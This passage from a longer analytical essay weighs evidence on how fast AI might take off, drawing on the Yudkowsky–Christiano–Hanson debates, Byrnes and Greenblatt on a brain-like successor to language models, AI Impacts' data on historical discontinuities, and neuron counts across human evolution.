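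How large the jump looks depends on the comparison. Strength in Go is often measured in Elo points, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for every one lost. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt estimates from DeepMind's training chart that one version of AlphaGo Zero gained about 1,600 points in 25 hours, rising from about 2,400 (roughly the level of the thousandth-best human) at hour 15 of training to about 4,000 (somewhat above the best human) at hour 40. However, the 89–11 result against AlphaGo Master implies a lead of only about 360 points over the best previous program.

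Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* explains why the smaller figure matters more for takeoff. AI systems usually go from very bad to very good within days of training, and they would do so even if the whole field were progressing smoothly. The relevant comparison is between a new system and the best one others already have. By that measure, AlphaGo Zero was a clear advance, but it did not take AI from human level to far beyond it, because AlphaGo Master had already done so.

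Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about *lumpiness*, which is how much of the total value of progress in a field comes from a few large advances instead of many small ones. Research on innovation in general finds that most of the value comes from many small advances, with rare exceptions such as nuclear weapons. In his reply, Hanson argued that one large gain in AI shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often gains of each size occur, just as one large earthquake shouldn't much change estimates for earthquakes, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

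A made-up example shows when he is right. Suppose that 2% of notable AI results are huge on the smooth theory, and 10% are on the lumpy theory. One randomly picked result that turns out to be huge favours the lumpy theory by 5 to 1, and two favour it by 25 to 1. But people talked about AlphaGo Zero because it was striking, so it was not a random pick. If there were 50 notable results in the period, both theories make at least one huge result likely (64% on the smooth theory and 99% on the lumpy one), so learning that there was at least one favours the lumpy theory by only about 1.6 to 1. If AlphaGo Zero was the only huge result among the 50, the evidence favours the smooth theory by about 13 to 1, because the lumpy theory predicted around five.

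Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's view could never be proven wrong before the world ended, since Hanson could always call each new system too narrow to count. Hanson answered by naming evidence that would change his mind, including an unusually uneven pattern of citations in AI research. This was a fair answer because people could check for that evidence.

AI Impacts considered the related program AlphaZero and said a single discontinuity wouldn't much raise its expectation of others. It said it would take a discontinuity more seriously if people had already been trying hard to improve the measure that jumped. Go meets that condition better than most games, since programmers had worked on it for decades.

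Go is also an unusually favourable case for fast learning. Its rules are exact, so a computer can simulate it perfectly, and every game ends with a clear winner. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in three days, and losing had no consequences. A system learning to run a company or develop a drug would have to wait for customers to respond or cells to grow. AlphaGo Zero therefore shows that human knowledge can be unnecessary and that nothing special slows a learning system down when it reaches human level, but not how quickly a system would pass that level when practice is slow and expensive.

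Hanson also expected general systems to need many more parts than a program for one game. Language models are evidence against that view, because they are general and their method is simple. Yudkowsky had expected a simple method, though he later said he was surprised by how little architectural complexity they needed. But they became general over several generations of models and with enormous increases in compute, so the improvement took years, as Christiano expected.

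### A brain-like successor to language models

Byrnes makes the most detailed recent case for a large jump. He doesn't think language models will ever reach superintelligence, but he expects their successor to improve suddenly. He says that readers who disagree with him about language models will naturally reject his conclusion too.

Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early, but it's unclear how they could get much beyond what people already know. Byrnes expects an AI that works like the brain to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. For a long time, it would struggle to outperform language models at anything. By the time it did something impressive, it would have mastered language and original intellectual work, and any obstacle to superintelligence he can think of would have stopped it earlier. He therefore expects nearly all of the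 difficulty to come before anyone takes notice.

*Foom & Doom 1* estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. The scenario *AI 2027*, which assumes that language models lead to superintelligence, puts the same transition at millions of person-years. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that the transition will take at most two years and might happen within a single training run. AI that improves itself could shorten this further, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

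Training would need about as much hardware as one consumer gaming chip, or a thousandth of the compute developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so training would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which tens of thousands of groups could afford.

Byrnes also challenges people who expect a smooth takeoff to name a bottleneck that would let the new AI do impressive work but keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research. He doesn't see what it could be, especially since researchers who got stuck could look for tricks in some 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works.

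Greenblatt answers that the bottleneck is efficiency. The first brain-like AI that can match top experts might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take a while. By one estimate from the same discussion, a brain uses roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime, so the first such AI might need about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is fifteen times the compute used for GPT-4, which a large company can afford and a small group can't. Greenblatt therefore expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody with a much larger cluster will train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

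He also doesn't accept that a simple core means quick development. He says the essentials of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, but getting from those essentials to the models of 2025 still took many years of research.

Another commenter used Byrnes's own example against him, arguing that evolution can only make small changes that are each useful at the time. If the brain's method contains, say, 20 innovations, then each must have helped before the later ones existed, and AI researchers who find a few of them should get a partly capable system. The commenter admitted that one of the 20 could still account for most of the value. Somebody else pointed out that researchers needn't find the parts in the order evolution did. Anyone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may get nothing from it until the last piece is in, even though the cruder engines that led to it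 all worked. Byrnes replied that a brain-like AI with essential parts missing wouldn't do anything language models can't, so it wouldn't impress anyone, and that his claim covers only what happens after that stage.

That reply defends his claim but makes it harder to test. If partial versions never look impressive, then no early result can count against him, and people would only learn he was wrong if the first impressive system appeared and then failed to become superintelligent within a couple of years.

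Greenblatt also thinks developers would train a brain-like AI partly on human text, even though brains don't learn that way, because it would give them something useful sooner. Byrnes doubts this would help. He imagines giving a person, Alice, a module that makes her repeat whatever she has heard people say in similar situations. Alice now asks about things she doesn't understand, and the module would interfere with her asking. This is a good objection to one crude way of using human data, but Greenblatt's argument only requires that some way works, and developers would have a strong commercial reason to look for one.

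Byrnes and Greenblatt also read the history of Go differently. Byrnes compares language models to the older Go programs, and the coming paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt points out that the older programs were not much worse than good human players. If the comparison holds, language models will do a large share of human work before the new paradigm overtakes the best people over a year or two, using a vast amount of compute. That would be a fast takeoff by most standards, but very different from the "brain in a box in a basement" scenario.

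Greenblatt uses AlphaZero to estimate how much compute it takes to cross the human range. He puts a skilled player at about 2 standard deviations above the median Go player, and a strongly superhuman one at 7.5. AlphaZero gained between 2 and 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute, so he estimates that going from skilled to strongly superhuman took 30× to 300× more compute. He expects AI in general to improve more slowly at the point when it matches top humans, by about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same improvement would take about 38,000× more compute.

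If effective compute grows 40× a year, a 30× to 300× increase would take 11 to 19 months, and a 38,000× increase would take a little under three years. A brain-like AI could cross faster if it gained more from each tenfold increase in effective compute. Greenblatt can imagine a gain of 4 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase, which he thinks would shorten the crossing to months or maybe weeks. These estimates all assume that standard deviations of human ability are a sensible unit for measuring a machine's ability, which is easier to accept for Go than for science.

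Greenblatt's disagreement with Byrnes is smaller than it might seem. In 2025 he gave about a 3% chance to the basement scenario, in which a small team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 top data-centre chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI. But he put the chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress at 10% before AI can fully automate AI research and 20% before extreme superintelligence. He equated two years of progress with about a 400× increase in effective compute. He thought people in AI safety tended to underrate the possibility of such a jump.

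In a follow-up, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) took up Greenblatt's question of whether a new method improves through a long series of small efficiency gains. A new paradigm could mature quickly if AI researchers usually get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they start trying, but not if there are always thousands of person-years of improvements left to find. Byrnes thinks the history of language models fits the first case better, once one separates better algorithms from better data and one-off changes such as the transformer. He calls this weak evidence, and it depends on a breakdown of past gains that other people dispute.

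### Arguments that assume their conclusion

A common complaint against fast-takeoff arguments is that they describe a fast takeoff instead of giving a reason to expect one. Fodor makes this complaint at length in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018), which goes through the arguments in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

Bostrom suggests that an AI might have two subsystems, one of which adds nothing to overall performance until it passes a threshold. If that subsystem is improving rapidly when it reaches the threshold, overall performance will rise sharply. Fodor replies that Bostrom assumes the rapid improvement he has to establish. Bostrom also argues that the gap between a very unintelligent person and Einstein may be tiny on the full scale of possible minds, so an AI could cross it quickly. Fodor answers that a short distance takes a long time to cover if progress is slow. One of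 Fodor's commenters objected that distance and time should at least be correlated. That is fair, but a correlation doesn't show that an AI would cross the gap in days rather than years.

Bostrom argues that if one key insight is holding back human-level AI, then AI might leap from below human level to radically above it when somebody finds that insight. The conditional is reasonable, but Fodor disputes its premise. He thinks it grossly implausible that a single insight would be enough, given how complicated human intelligence is and how slowly and steadily AI had progressed for 60 years. But a commenter remembered AI's history as rather jumpy, and one would also expect slow progress while a key insight was missing. Fodor shows that Bostrom hasn't established that a single insight is missing, but he doesn't rule it out.

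Fodor's reply about hardware has held up less well. Bostrom thought that an AI might suddenly improve when its developers gave it far more computing power. Fodor answered that nobody would develop a promising AI on weak hardware while better hardware was available. That made sense in 2018, but companies have since built huge data centres for language models, and they could switch these to a new method as soon as it looked promising. The method could then gain computing power suddenly without anyone having passed up a profit beforehand.

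AI Impacts is less combative but reaches a similar conclusion. It found only about five confirmed technological jumps worth more than ten years of past progress, along with several likely ones, and treats that low rate as the default. It then considers reasons why AGI might be different. The table lists those not yet covered in detail.

| Reason to expect a jump | Reply from AI Impacts | What would make the reason stronger |
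|---|---|---|
| Once one AGI exists, people can run a huge number of copies | The same is true of an audio player, but each copy replaces one that was only slightly worse | A separate jump in the quality of a single system |
| A new kind of technology can start at a high level, as the first aeroplane was already 40 feet wide | Traits that start high are rarely important ones, because people have usually made progress on important goals by other means | A past case in which something important did start high |
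| An AI that replaces a person must be good enough at every part of the job, so it will be superhuman at most of them | People can use AI for some parts of the job before it can do the rest | Evidence that people and AI can't share the work |
| AI becomes much more valuable when it goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better | People differ widely in skill, and AI is ahead on some tasks while behind on others | Evidence that the human range is very narrow |
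| AI that improves AI creates a feedback loop | Feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate | Measurements that imply an unusually fast loop |

Most of these replies are based on the same observation, that other technologies also have the feature in question and don't usually advance in jumps. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the feature alone is enough to cause a jump. People started using AI for parts of their jobs long before it could do whole ones, which fits the reply about replacing workers.

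The reply about copying is weaker because it assumes that a slightly worse system is already running on most of the machines. This is Christiano's claim that weaker versions come first, which Yudkowsky and Byrnes deny. The reply therefore assumes a gradual gain, much as Bostrom, according to Fodor, assumes a rapid one. AI Impacts partly acknowledges this by saying that copying could amplify a jump that had some other cause.

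AI Impacts replies to the "one algorithm" argument that people have invented many simple things without causing large jumps. It would be convinced if someone showed that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Byrnes offers the brain as evidence of simplicity, but he gives no record of simple inventions that caused jumps and agrees that such cases are rare.

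### What ignorance of the size allows

Even if current AI lacks an important ingredient, that is not evidence that adding it would produce a large jump. Before every past advance, large or small, AI lacked whatever that advance supplied. If an ingredient is as certain to be missing before a 3× jump as before a 3,000× jump, then learning that one is missing does not change the relative odds of the two jumps.

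Not knowing the size of the next advance does not establish that a huge jump is a serious possibility, or justify assuming that the advance will be ordinary, though people sometimes argue for each. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the advance will cut the compute needed for some ability by a factor of between 1 and 1,000,000, and wants the probability that the factor is more than 1,000. Treating every factor in that range as equally likely gives 99.9%. Treating every order of magnitude as equally likely gives 50%. The forecaster could instead consider the fraction of the old compute that will still be needed, which lies between one millionth and 1. Treating every such fraction as equally likely gives 0.1%. The forecaster has the same information in all three cases, so the answer depends entirely on the choice of scale.

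In this debate, forecasters who want a probability that AI will cause a sudden large change start from a base rate. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, defended this approach in a discussion that followed the one between Christiano and Yudkowsky. If one technology in 20 has caused a sudden large change, he would start at about 5% for AI and then look for evidence that should change his estimate. He compared it to guessing whether a stranger called Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. With no other information, an estimate of less than 10% is sensible. Learning that she loves Halloween should raise it somewhat, and learning that she runs a haunted house every year should raise it a lot.

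Bensinger thought that the general record of technology was nearly useless here. If an alien had told people in 1800 that new physics would one day allow a bomb that could destroy a city, the history of ships and buildings would not have helped them guess how powerful it would be, because that depended on the physics. He also compared Shah's method to walking into a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books. He thought AGI should be compared with human intelligence, which has already taken over the world once, rather than with steam engines and telescopes.

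Shah agreed that entirely new physics would be a good reason to move far from 5%, but he saw no equivalent for AI, since he had no reason to think that brains are a different kind of thing from neural networks. The disagreement is then about whether anybody knows whether AI involves a comparable qualitative gap.

Another set of made-up numbers shows how much the chance of a very large jump depends on whether AGI needs a new kind of mechanism. Suppose that chance is 5% if AGI comes from more progress of the usual kind, and 50% if it depends on a mechanism as different from current AI as nuclear fission was from gunpowder. A forecaster who gives the new mechanism a 10% chance should put the overall chance of a very large jump at 9.5%. That rises to 27.5% for a forecaster who gives it 50%, and to 45.5% for one who gives it 90%. The three could differ this much even if they agreed about AlphaGo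 Zero, the Wright brothers and every other case in the debate.

The 50% figure is no better supported than anything else here, because there are so few relevant cases. Yudkowsky treated natural selection, humans and AGI as an obvious set, but conceded that they are too few and too different for proper statistics. Christiano asked why the set didn't also include *Homo erectus* and current AI, which would make the steps between its members much smaller. People who start from 5% have more data, but most of it concerns technologies that don't think. Even past progress in AI may be a less reliable guide, if Forethought is right about the effect of algorithms whose gains grow with scale.

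Ngo suggested a use for the historical record that survives Bensinger's objection, which is to estimate how often researchers make great leaps of insight. If such leaps are rare in every field, then a route to AGI that doesn't need one is more likely to get there first. Bensinger replied that this still doesn't show how powerful the result would be, and he was right. But it is evidence about which of the two kinds of progress will reach AGI first, and that was the only thing the three forecasters in the example above disagreed about.

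## The record of past technologies

A forecaster who starts from a base rate, as Shah does, needs to know how often technologies have jumped ahead of their earlier trends. AI Impacts tried to find out in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it updated until 2020. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the main result, which was that ten events each took some measure of technology more than a century ahead of its trend.

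The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. Many came from readers, some answering a bounty, and others from searching Google Images for graphs with a sudden jump, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. For each case they followed up, they looked for a measure of progress, such as how much cotton one worker could clean in a day, and drew a trend through the earlier records. They used a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data very clearly had another shape, and they started a new trend once growth had plainly sped up.

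They then measured each jump in years. Suppose the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention now raises it to 800. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the invention is a 95-year discontinuity.

When earlier records are sparse or erratic, almost any new one will fall off the trend line. The researchers therefore called a jump "robust" only if they judged it a clear departure from an established trend. Across 38 trends (Grace gives 37 in one place), they found 63 events that put a measure at least ten years ahead of trend. Only 15 were robust, and ten of those put the measure more than a century ahead. That is still more than the five or so confirmed jumps in AI Impacts' discussion of AGI, and Grace came away thinking discontinuities are more common than she had believed.

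The table lists the ten, with the size of each jump in years and as a multiple of the previous record.

| Event | Measure | Years of past progress | Multiple of previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | 8,500 | 4.8 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | 32 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | 400 | 5.3 |
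| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 | 78 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 | 2.5 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 | 4.1 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 130 | 1.9 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | 6,800 | 2,400 |
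| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 | 35 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 | 2.7 |

A jump can equal many years of progress without being a large multiple of the previous record. The George Washington Bridge's span was less than twice the earlier record, but spans had been growing so slowly that the increase equaled 130 years of progress at the previous rate. Half of the ten events multiplied the record by less than five.

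### Nuclear weapons and superconductors

The usual way to compare explosives is by the mass of TNT that would do the same job as a kilogram of the explosive. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* starts from gunpowder, at about 0.5 in the year 800, and finds that the best explosive before the bomb reached 1.85 in 1942. That is a 3.7-fold improvement in 1,142 years, or just over 0.1% a year. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 reached about 4,500. At the old rate, the same improvement would have taken

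ln(4,500 ÷ 1.85) ÷ [ln(1.85 ÷ 0.5) ÷ 1,142] ≈ 6,800 years.

Fitting a straight line to the same points instead of an exponential gives 3.8 million years. Neither figure sensibly estimates when chemists would have matched the bomb, because chemical reactions release far too little energy. AI Impacts attributes the jump to the difference between chemical and nuclear energy, not to the threshold at which a chain reaction starts. Grace (2015) adds in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that people who compare AI to nuclear weapons usually have the chain reaction in mind, so the jump in explosive power isn't really evidence for their analogy.

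The first nuclear weapons showed no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, an early bomb cost about $335 million to build and exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT, or roughly $16,800 per ton. Including development costs raises this to about $111,000 per ton. A ton of actual TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. These figures are rough, and the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that nuclear bombing became about ten times cheaper than firebombing by 1950, once the United States had more than a hundred weapons. A technology can therefore jump on one measure years before it becomes better value for money.

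Heavy spending also makes it hard to tell how much of the jump came from physics alone. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, most physicists did not think a bomb was plausible until about 1939, and within a few years the United States had spent roughly 1% of a year's GDP on building bombs. The government may have spent so much because it expected a large jump. If so, people had some idea of the size of the advance beforehand, because they already knew about fission.

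A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The first one discovered, mercury, had to be cooled to within about 4 kelvin (K) of absolute zero. By 1986 the record was 35 K, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the earlier rate of progress at 0.41 K a year. In 1987 YBa₂Cu₃O₇ raised the record to 93 K. At the earlier rate, that 58 K gain would have taken about 141 years, so it came about 140 years early. Measured against an exponential trend through the same records, the jump would be only about 34 years, too small for the list of ten.

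The big surprise for physicists came in 1986, a year before the big jump, when a ceramic set a record of 35 K. The leading theory had appeared to rule out superconductivity above about 30 K, and the known superconductors were mostly metals and alloys. The ceramic was a new kind of superconductor, but it beat the old record by only 12 K. YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a variation on the same idea, then added almost five times as much. This fits both Christiano's expectation that a weaker version comes first and Yudkowsky's warning that it may not stay weak for long.

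### How the choice of cases and measures changes the base rate

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one robust jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. But AI Impacts picked these trends because somebody suspected a jump, so it treats the figure as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Even in this sample, such jumps accounted for only about 14% of total progress on average. There is also some bias in the other direction, because the researchers looked at some trends for only short periods and could have missed jumps.

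Nuño Sempere, who had separately looked into several of AI Impacts' cases, tried a less selective sample. He read the histories of 50 technologies and judged that 12 of them (24%) plausibly had a big discontinuity, relying on his own impression instead of fitting trends. His list includes aviation, aluminium and radar. Shah thought 24% was reasonable for the whole history of a field, but objected that several of the jumps happened when hardly anyone was working on the problem, which isn't true of AI.

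The size of a jump depends as much on how it is measured as on the technology. AI Impacts found that the Eiffel Tower was nearly 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures ever built, a record that had barely moved since the Middle Ages, but 54 years ahead when compared with the tallest structures standing at the time. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on a curve that steepens over time, which fits the data better. Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* puts the ship's lead at about 40 years.

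Some kinds of measure also show more jumps than others. The sixteen trends that track a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or a gun's rate of fire, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, including non-robust ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. The three trends that measured something close to value for money had none, although they were also the hardest to measure. Grace suspects that jumps are easier in things people aren't trying hard to improve, but had not tested this. For takeoff, overall ability matters more than any one feature, which is a reason to expect fewer jumps than in the whole sample. It isn't a strong reason, because a jump in a single feature, explosive energy per kilogram, changed world politics.

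Four of the ten largest jumps involved getting something across the Atlantic. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed didn't count towards the Atlantic record until 1919, when a plane could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern, and Grace points out that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted the jump.

The brain-like AI that Byrnes describes would look like a jump for the same reason if it overtook language models on a chart of the best AI available. A plane's speed can be measured even on a short flight, but Byrnes doesn't expect early brain-like AI to do anything measurably new, so it would be harder to draw a separate line that showed it coming.

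### How unevenly innovations differ in size

AI Impacts searched for extreme cases, so its data don't show how the sizes of ordinary advances vary. Hanson suggested measuring that variation with citations. Bigger advances usually attract more citations, so if AI progress is unusually lumpy, unusually few papers should receive most of the field's citations.

Hanson uses research on citations to compare AI with other fields. When researchers divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, most fields have nearly the same distribution. It is close to lognormal, meaning the logarithms of the citation counts roughly form a bell curve. A paper with ten times the average for its field and year is therefore about equally rare in most fields. Hanson expected machine learning to follow the same pattern.

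If citations are distributed in AI much as they are in other fields, that would be only weak evidence that AI progress isn't lumpy. Hanson himself noted that citations might reflect an advance's rank in its field instead of its size, so that the best paper of the year would get about the same share of citations whether it cut costs by 3× or by 3,000×. He thought this unlikely. But people are also more likely to cite a paper that already has many citations, which could produce similar curves in fields whose advances differ greatly in size.

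He later added that the value of patents might be a more direct measure. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, examined eight datasets on the returns from inventions and innovations, and found that the top 10% captured between 48% and 93% of the returns. If those returns followed a Pareto distribution, the tail exponent would be between about 1.5 and 1.03, and an invention that broke the record would on average be at least three times as valuable as the previous record-holder. But an invention's value also depends on its market, so a slight improvement to something everyone buys can earn more than a great improvement to something few people need.

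Algorithms are a closer comparison with AI research, and their gains are easier to measure. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, followed 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for solving the same problem. Some families never improved, while others gained more from better algorithms than from better hardware, so the average across families would be a poor forecast for any one of them.

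These gains can also grow with the size of the problem. If the old method takes *n*² steps to process *n* items and the new one takes *n* × log₂ *n*, the new method is about 100 times faster for 1,000 items and about 50,000 times faster for a million.

### An important result with a tiny gain

The *Great Eastern* was a huge jump in ship size that achieved rather little. Its owners never filled its cargo holds, and it ran at a loss for years before becoming a cable-laying ship. By contrast, a very important result in theoretical computer science in October 2026 barely improved speed.

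The result concerns two classic problems. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network of *n* points, and the textbook method takes about *n*³ steps. Despite decades of work, nobody had lowered either exponent. Researchers came to assume that nobody could, and used these assumptions to argue that many other problems must be hard too.

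*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) proved both assumptions false. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended it. The running-time exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP.

If everything else stays the same, lowering an exponent by *d* makes a method *n*ᵈ times faster. With *n* at 1 billion, 3SUM becomes about 1.7% faster (10^(9 × 0.0008) ≈ 1.017) and shortest paths about 1% faster (10^(9 × 0.0005) ≈ 1.010). To make 3SUM twice as fast, the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. These figures also ignore constant factors, such as extra work the new method does at each step, which could easily outweigh a 1.7% gain in practice.

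The result is important because it carries over to other problems. Computer scientists had shown that if 3SUM or shortest paths was hard, then a long list of other problems was hard too. Many of these proofs can also turn a fast method for one problem into a fast method for another, so a single algorithm sped up many problems at once, including a standard way of comparing RNA structures.

Other researchers quickly built on it. *Thin matrix products up to D <= N^0.172 and lossless reductions* (2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9945 and 2.9945, which raises the gain at 1 billion to about 12%. By mid-November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) had presented a different 3SUM algorithm that takes about five pages to explain. The paper also disproved the corresponding assumption for sums of five, seven and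 every larger odd count of numbers.

AI Impacts' method would be hard to apply to this advance. The exponent for 3SUM had stayed at exactly 2 for decades, so its earlier rate of progress was zero, and any fall would count as infinitely many years of progress. The same advance improves the running time on a billion numbers by 1.7%. Takeoff speed depends on something more like running time, though people who call an advance a breakthrough may be thinking of the exponent.

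The discovery does support one of Yudkowsky's and Byrnes's claims, that an idea can go undiscovered for a long time in a field full of capable people. The new algorithm adapts a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses an identity from 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, but these produced none of the gain. Theorists were looking for any improvement, but companies had little reason to pay for a gain of 1.7%. The case is therefore much weaker evidence that an idea of great commercial value could go undiscovered for as long.

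### Applying the record to AI

AI Impacts found a robust century-sized jump in 32% of the trends it examined, but that figure counts jumps at any time in the period covered, which was sometimes thousands of years. A fast takeoff needs a jump around the time AI reaches human level. The trends averaged about one jump per thousand years, which implies a chance of about 1% over ten years.

But calendar years may be the wrong unit when a field is moving quickly. On average, 1.4% of the new records in a trend were robust century-sized jumps. If AI sets 20 new records while it passes through the human range, that rate implies a 25% chance of at least one such jump. The same 38 trends thus give an estimate of 1% when counting by year and 25% when counting by record, and Shah's 5% lies between them. Both estimates are probably too high for technology in general, because of how AI Impacts chose its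 cases.

The record is also hard to apply to AI because AI is improving far faster than any of these technologies did. If effective compute grows 40× a year, a jump of ten years' progress would require a single advance worth 10¹⁶×, and a jump of a century's progress would require about 10¹⁶⁰×. No plausible discovery is that large, so a forecaster can be nearly certain that AI won't have a discontinuity of the kind AI Impacts counted. But a jump of two years' progress could be enough for a fast takeoff.

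Comparing multiples avoids this problem. An advance that multiplied AI's effective compute by 2,400, as nuclear weapons multiplied explosive energy per kilogram, would equal about two years of progress. A 78× advance, like the second telegraph cable, would equal 14 months, and a 5× advance, typical of the ten events, about five months. The comparison is loose, because doubling the span of a bridge isn't the same as doubling the compute behind an AI model. Still, AI Impacts was searching for extreme cases, and only one of the ten most extreme it found would put AI as much as two years ahead.

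A change in the rate of progress around a jump may matter more than the jump itself. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a discontinuity coincided with at least one of the changes. Grace describes this as a quick observation that somebody should check. After the discovery of YBa₂Cu₃O₇, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 K a year, up from 0.41 K. At the new rate, ordinary progress adds as much as the jump did in about ten years, instead of the 141 it would have taken at the old rate.

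## Human evolution as evidence

The comparison Bensinger preferred, between AGI and human intelligence, rests on a single known case, human evolution. People who expect a fast takeoff often cite it. Their argument goes like this:

1. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards.
2. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and the human brain is three or four times larger.
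3. Humans have built nuclear reactors and gone to the moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing comparable.
4. So a fairly small change to a mind's design can greatly increase what it can do.
5. AI could therefore improve just as much after a similarly small change.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky supports step 4 by arguing that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, and that everything in a chimpanzee's genome had to be useful for living as a chimpanzee. Humans then became capable in many fields at once, including metallurgy and nuclear physics, which none of their ancestors had needed. Too few genes changed for each field to have its own genes, so he concludes that some compact change must improve ability across many fields. AI developers could come across a similar change.

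In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that human ancestors' brains got slightly bigger and better one step at a time, and that this was enough to open a huge gap. They don't know whether communication, abstract concepts or a mixture of many things may have taken humans over the threshold, so they can't tell how far current AI is from a threshold of its own.

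### More brain or a different brain

The human brain might be more powerful than a chimpanzee's because it has more of the same things, or because it works differently. Only a difference in how it works would be a qualitative advance.

A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 400 grams and a human's about 1,500, but weight alone is a poor guide to the number of neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted neurons by breaking brain tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that a primate brain with ten times as many neurons is about 11 times heavier, whereas a rodent brain with ten times as many is 35 times heavier. The primate rule, which she worked out without human data, predicts 93 billion neurons for a 1.5 kg brain, while the rodent rule predicts 12 billion. Four human brains had 86 billion on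 average, 8% fewer than the primate rule predicts.

The human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. Suzana Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) also estimates the number of neurons in apes and in extinct relatives of humans. These estimates are predictions from the relationship between brain size and neuron number in primates rather than counts, and those for extinct species rely on the volume of fossil skulls.

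| Species | Estimated neurons |
|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion |
| Gorilla | 33 billion |
| *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* | 27–35 billion |
| Early *Homo* species | 50–60 billion |
| *Homo erectus* | 62 billion |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals | 76–90 billion |
| Modern humans | 86 billion |

Neanderthals had about as many neurons as modern humans but never developed science, and modern humans went without it for most of their history. The number of neurons therefore can't fully explain why humans developed science. Herculano-Houzel also points out that a gorilla has roughly three times as many neurons as a baboon, and a human roughly three times as many as a gorilla, but the step from baboon to gorilla didn't lead to anything like spaceflight. She suggests that ability may rise exponentially with the number of neurons or may pass a threshold, but she had no measurements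 of ability that could show either.

The well-known counts of neurons in the human brain are uncertain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) shows that four brains are enough only to place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A second group used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with a range of 61 to 73 billion for the true mean. Those brains were lighter, but they still had 17% fewer neurons than the roughly 81 billion that the primate rule predicts for their average weight. If the true human average is anywhere from 61 to 99 billion, humans have between 2.2 and 3.5 times the estimated number of neurons in chimpanzees. The evolutionary argument holds throughout this range because it requires only a modest difference.

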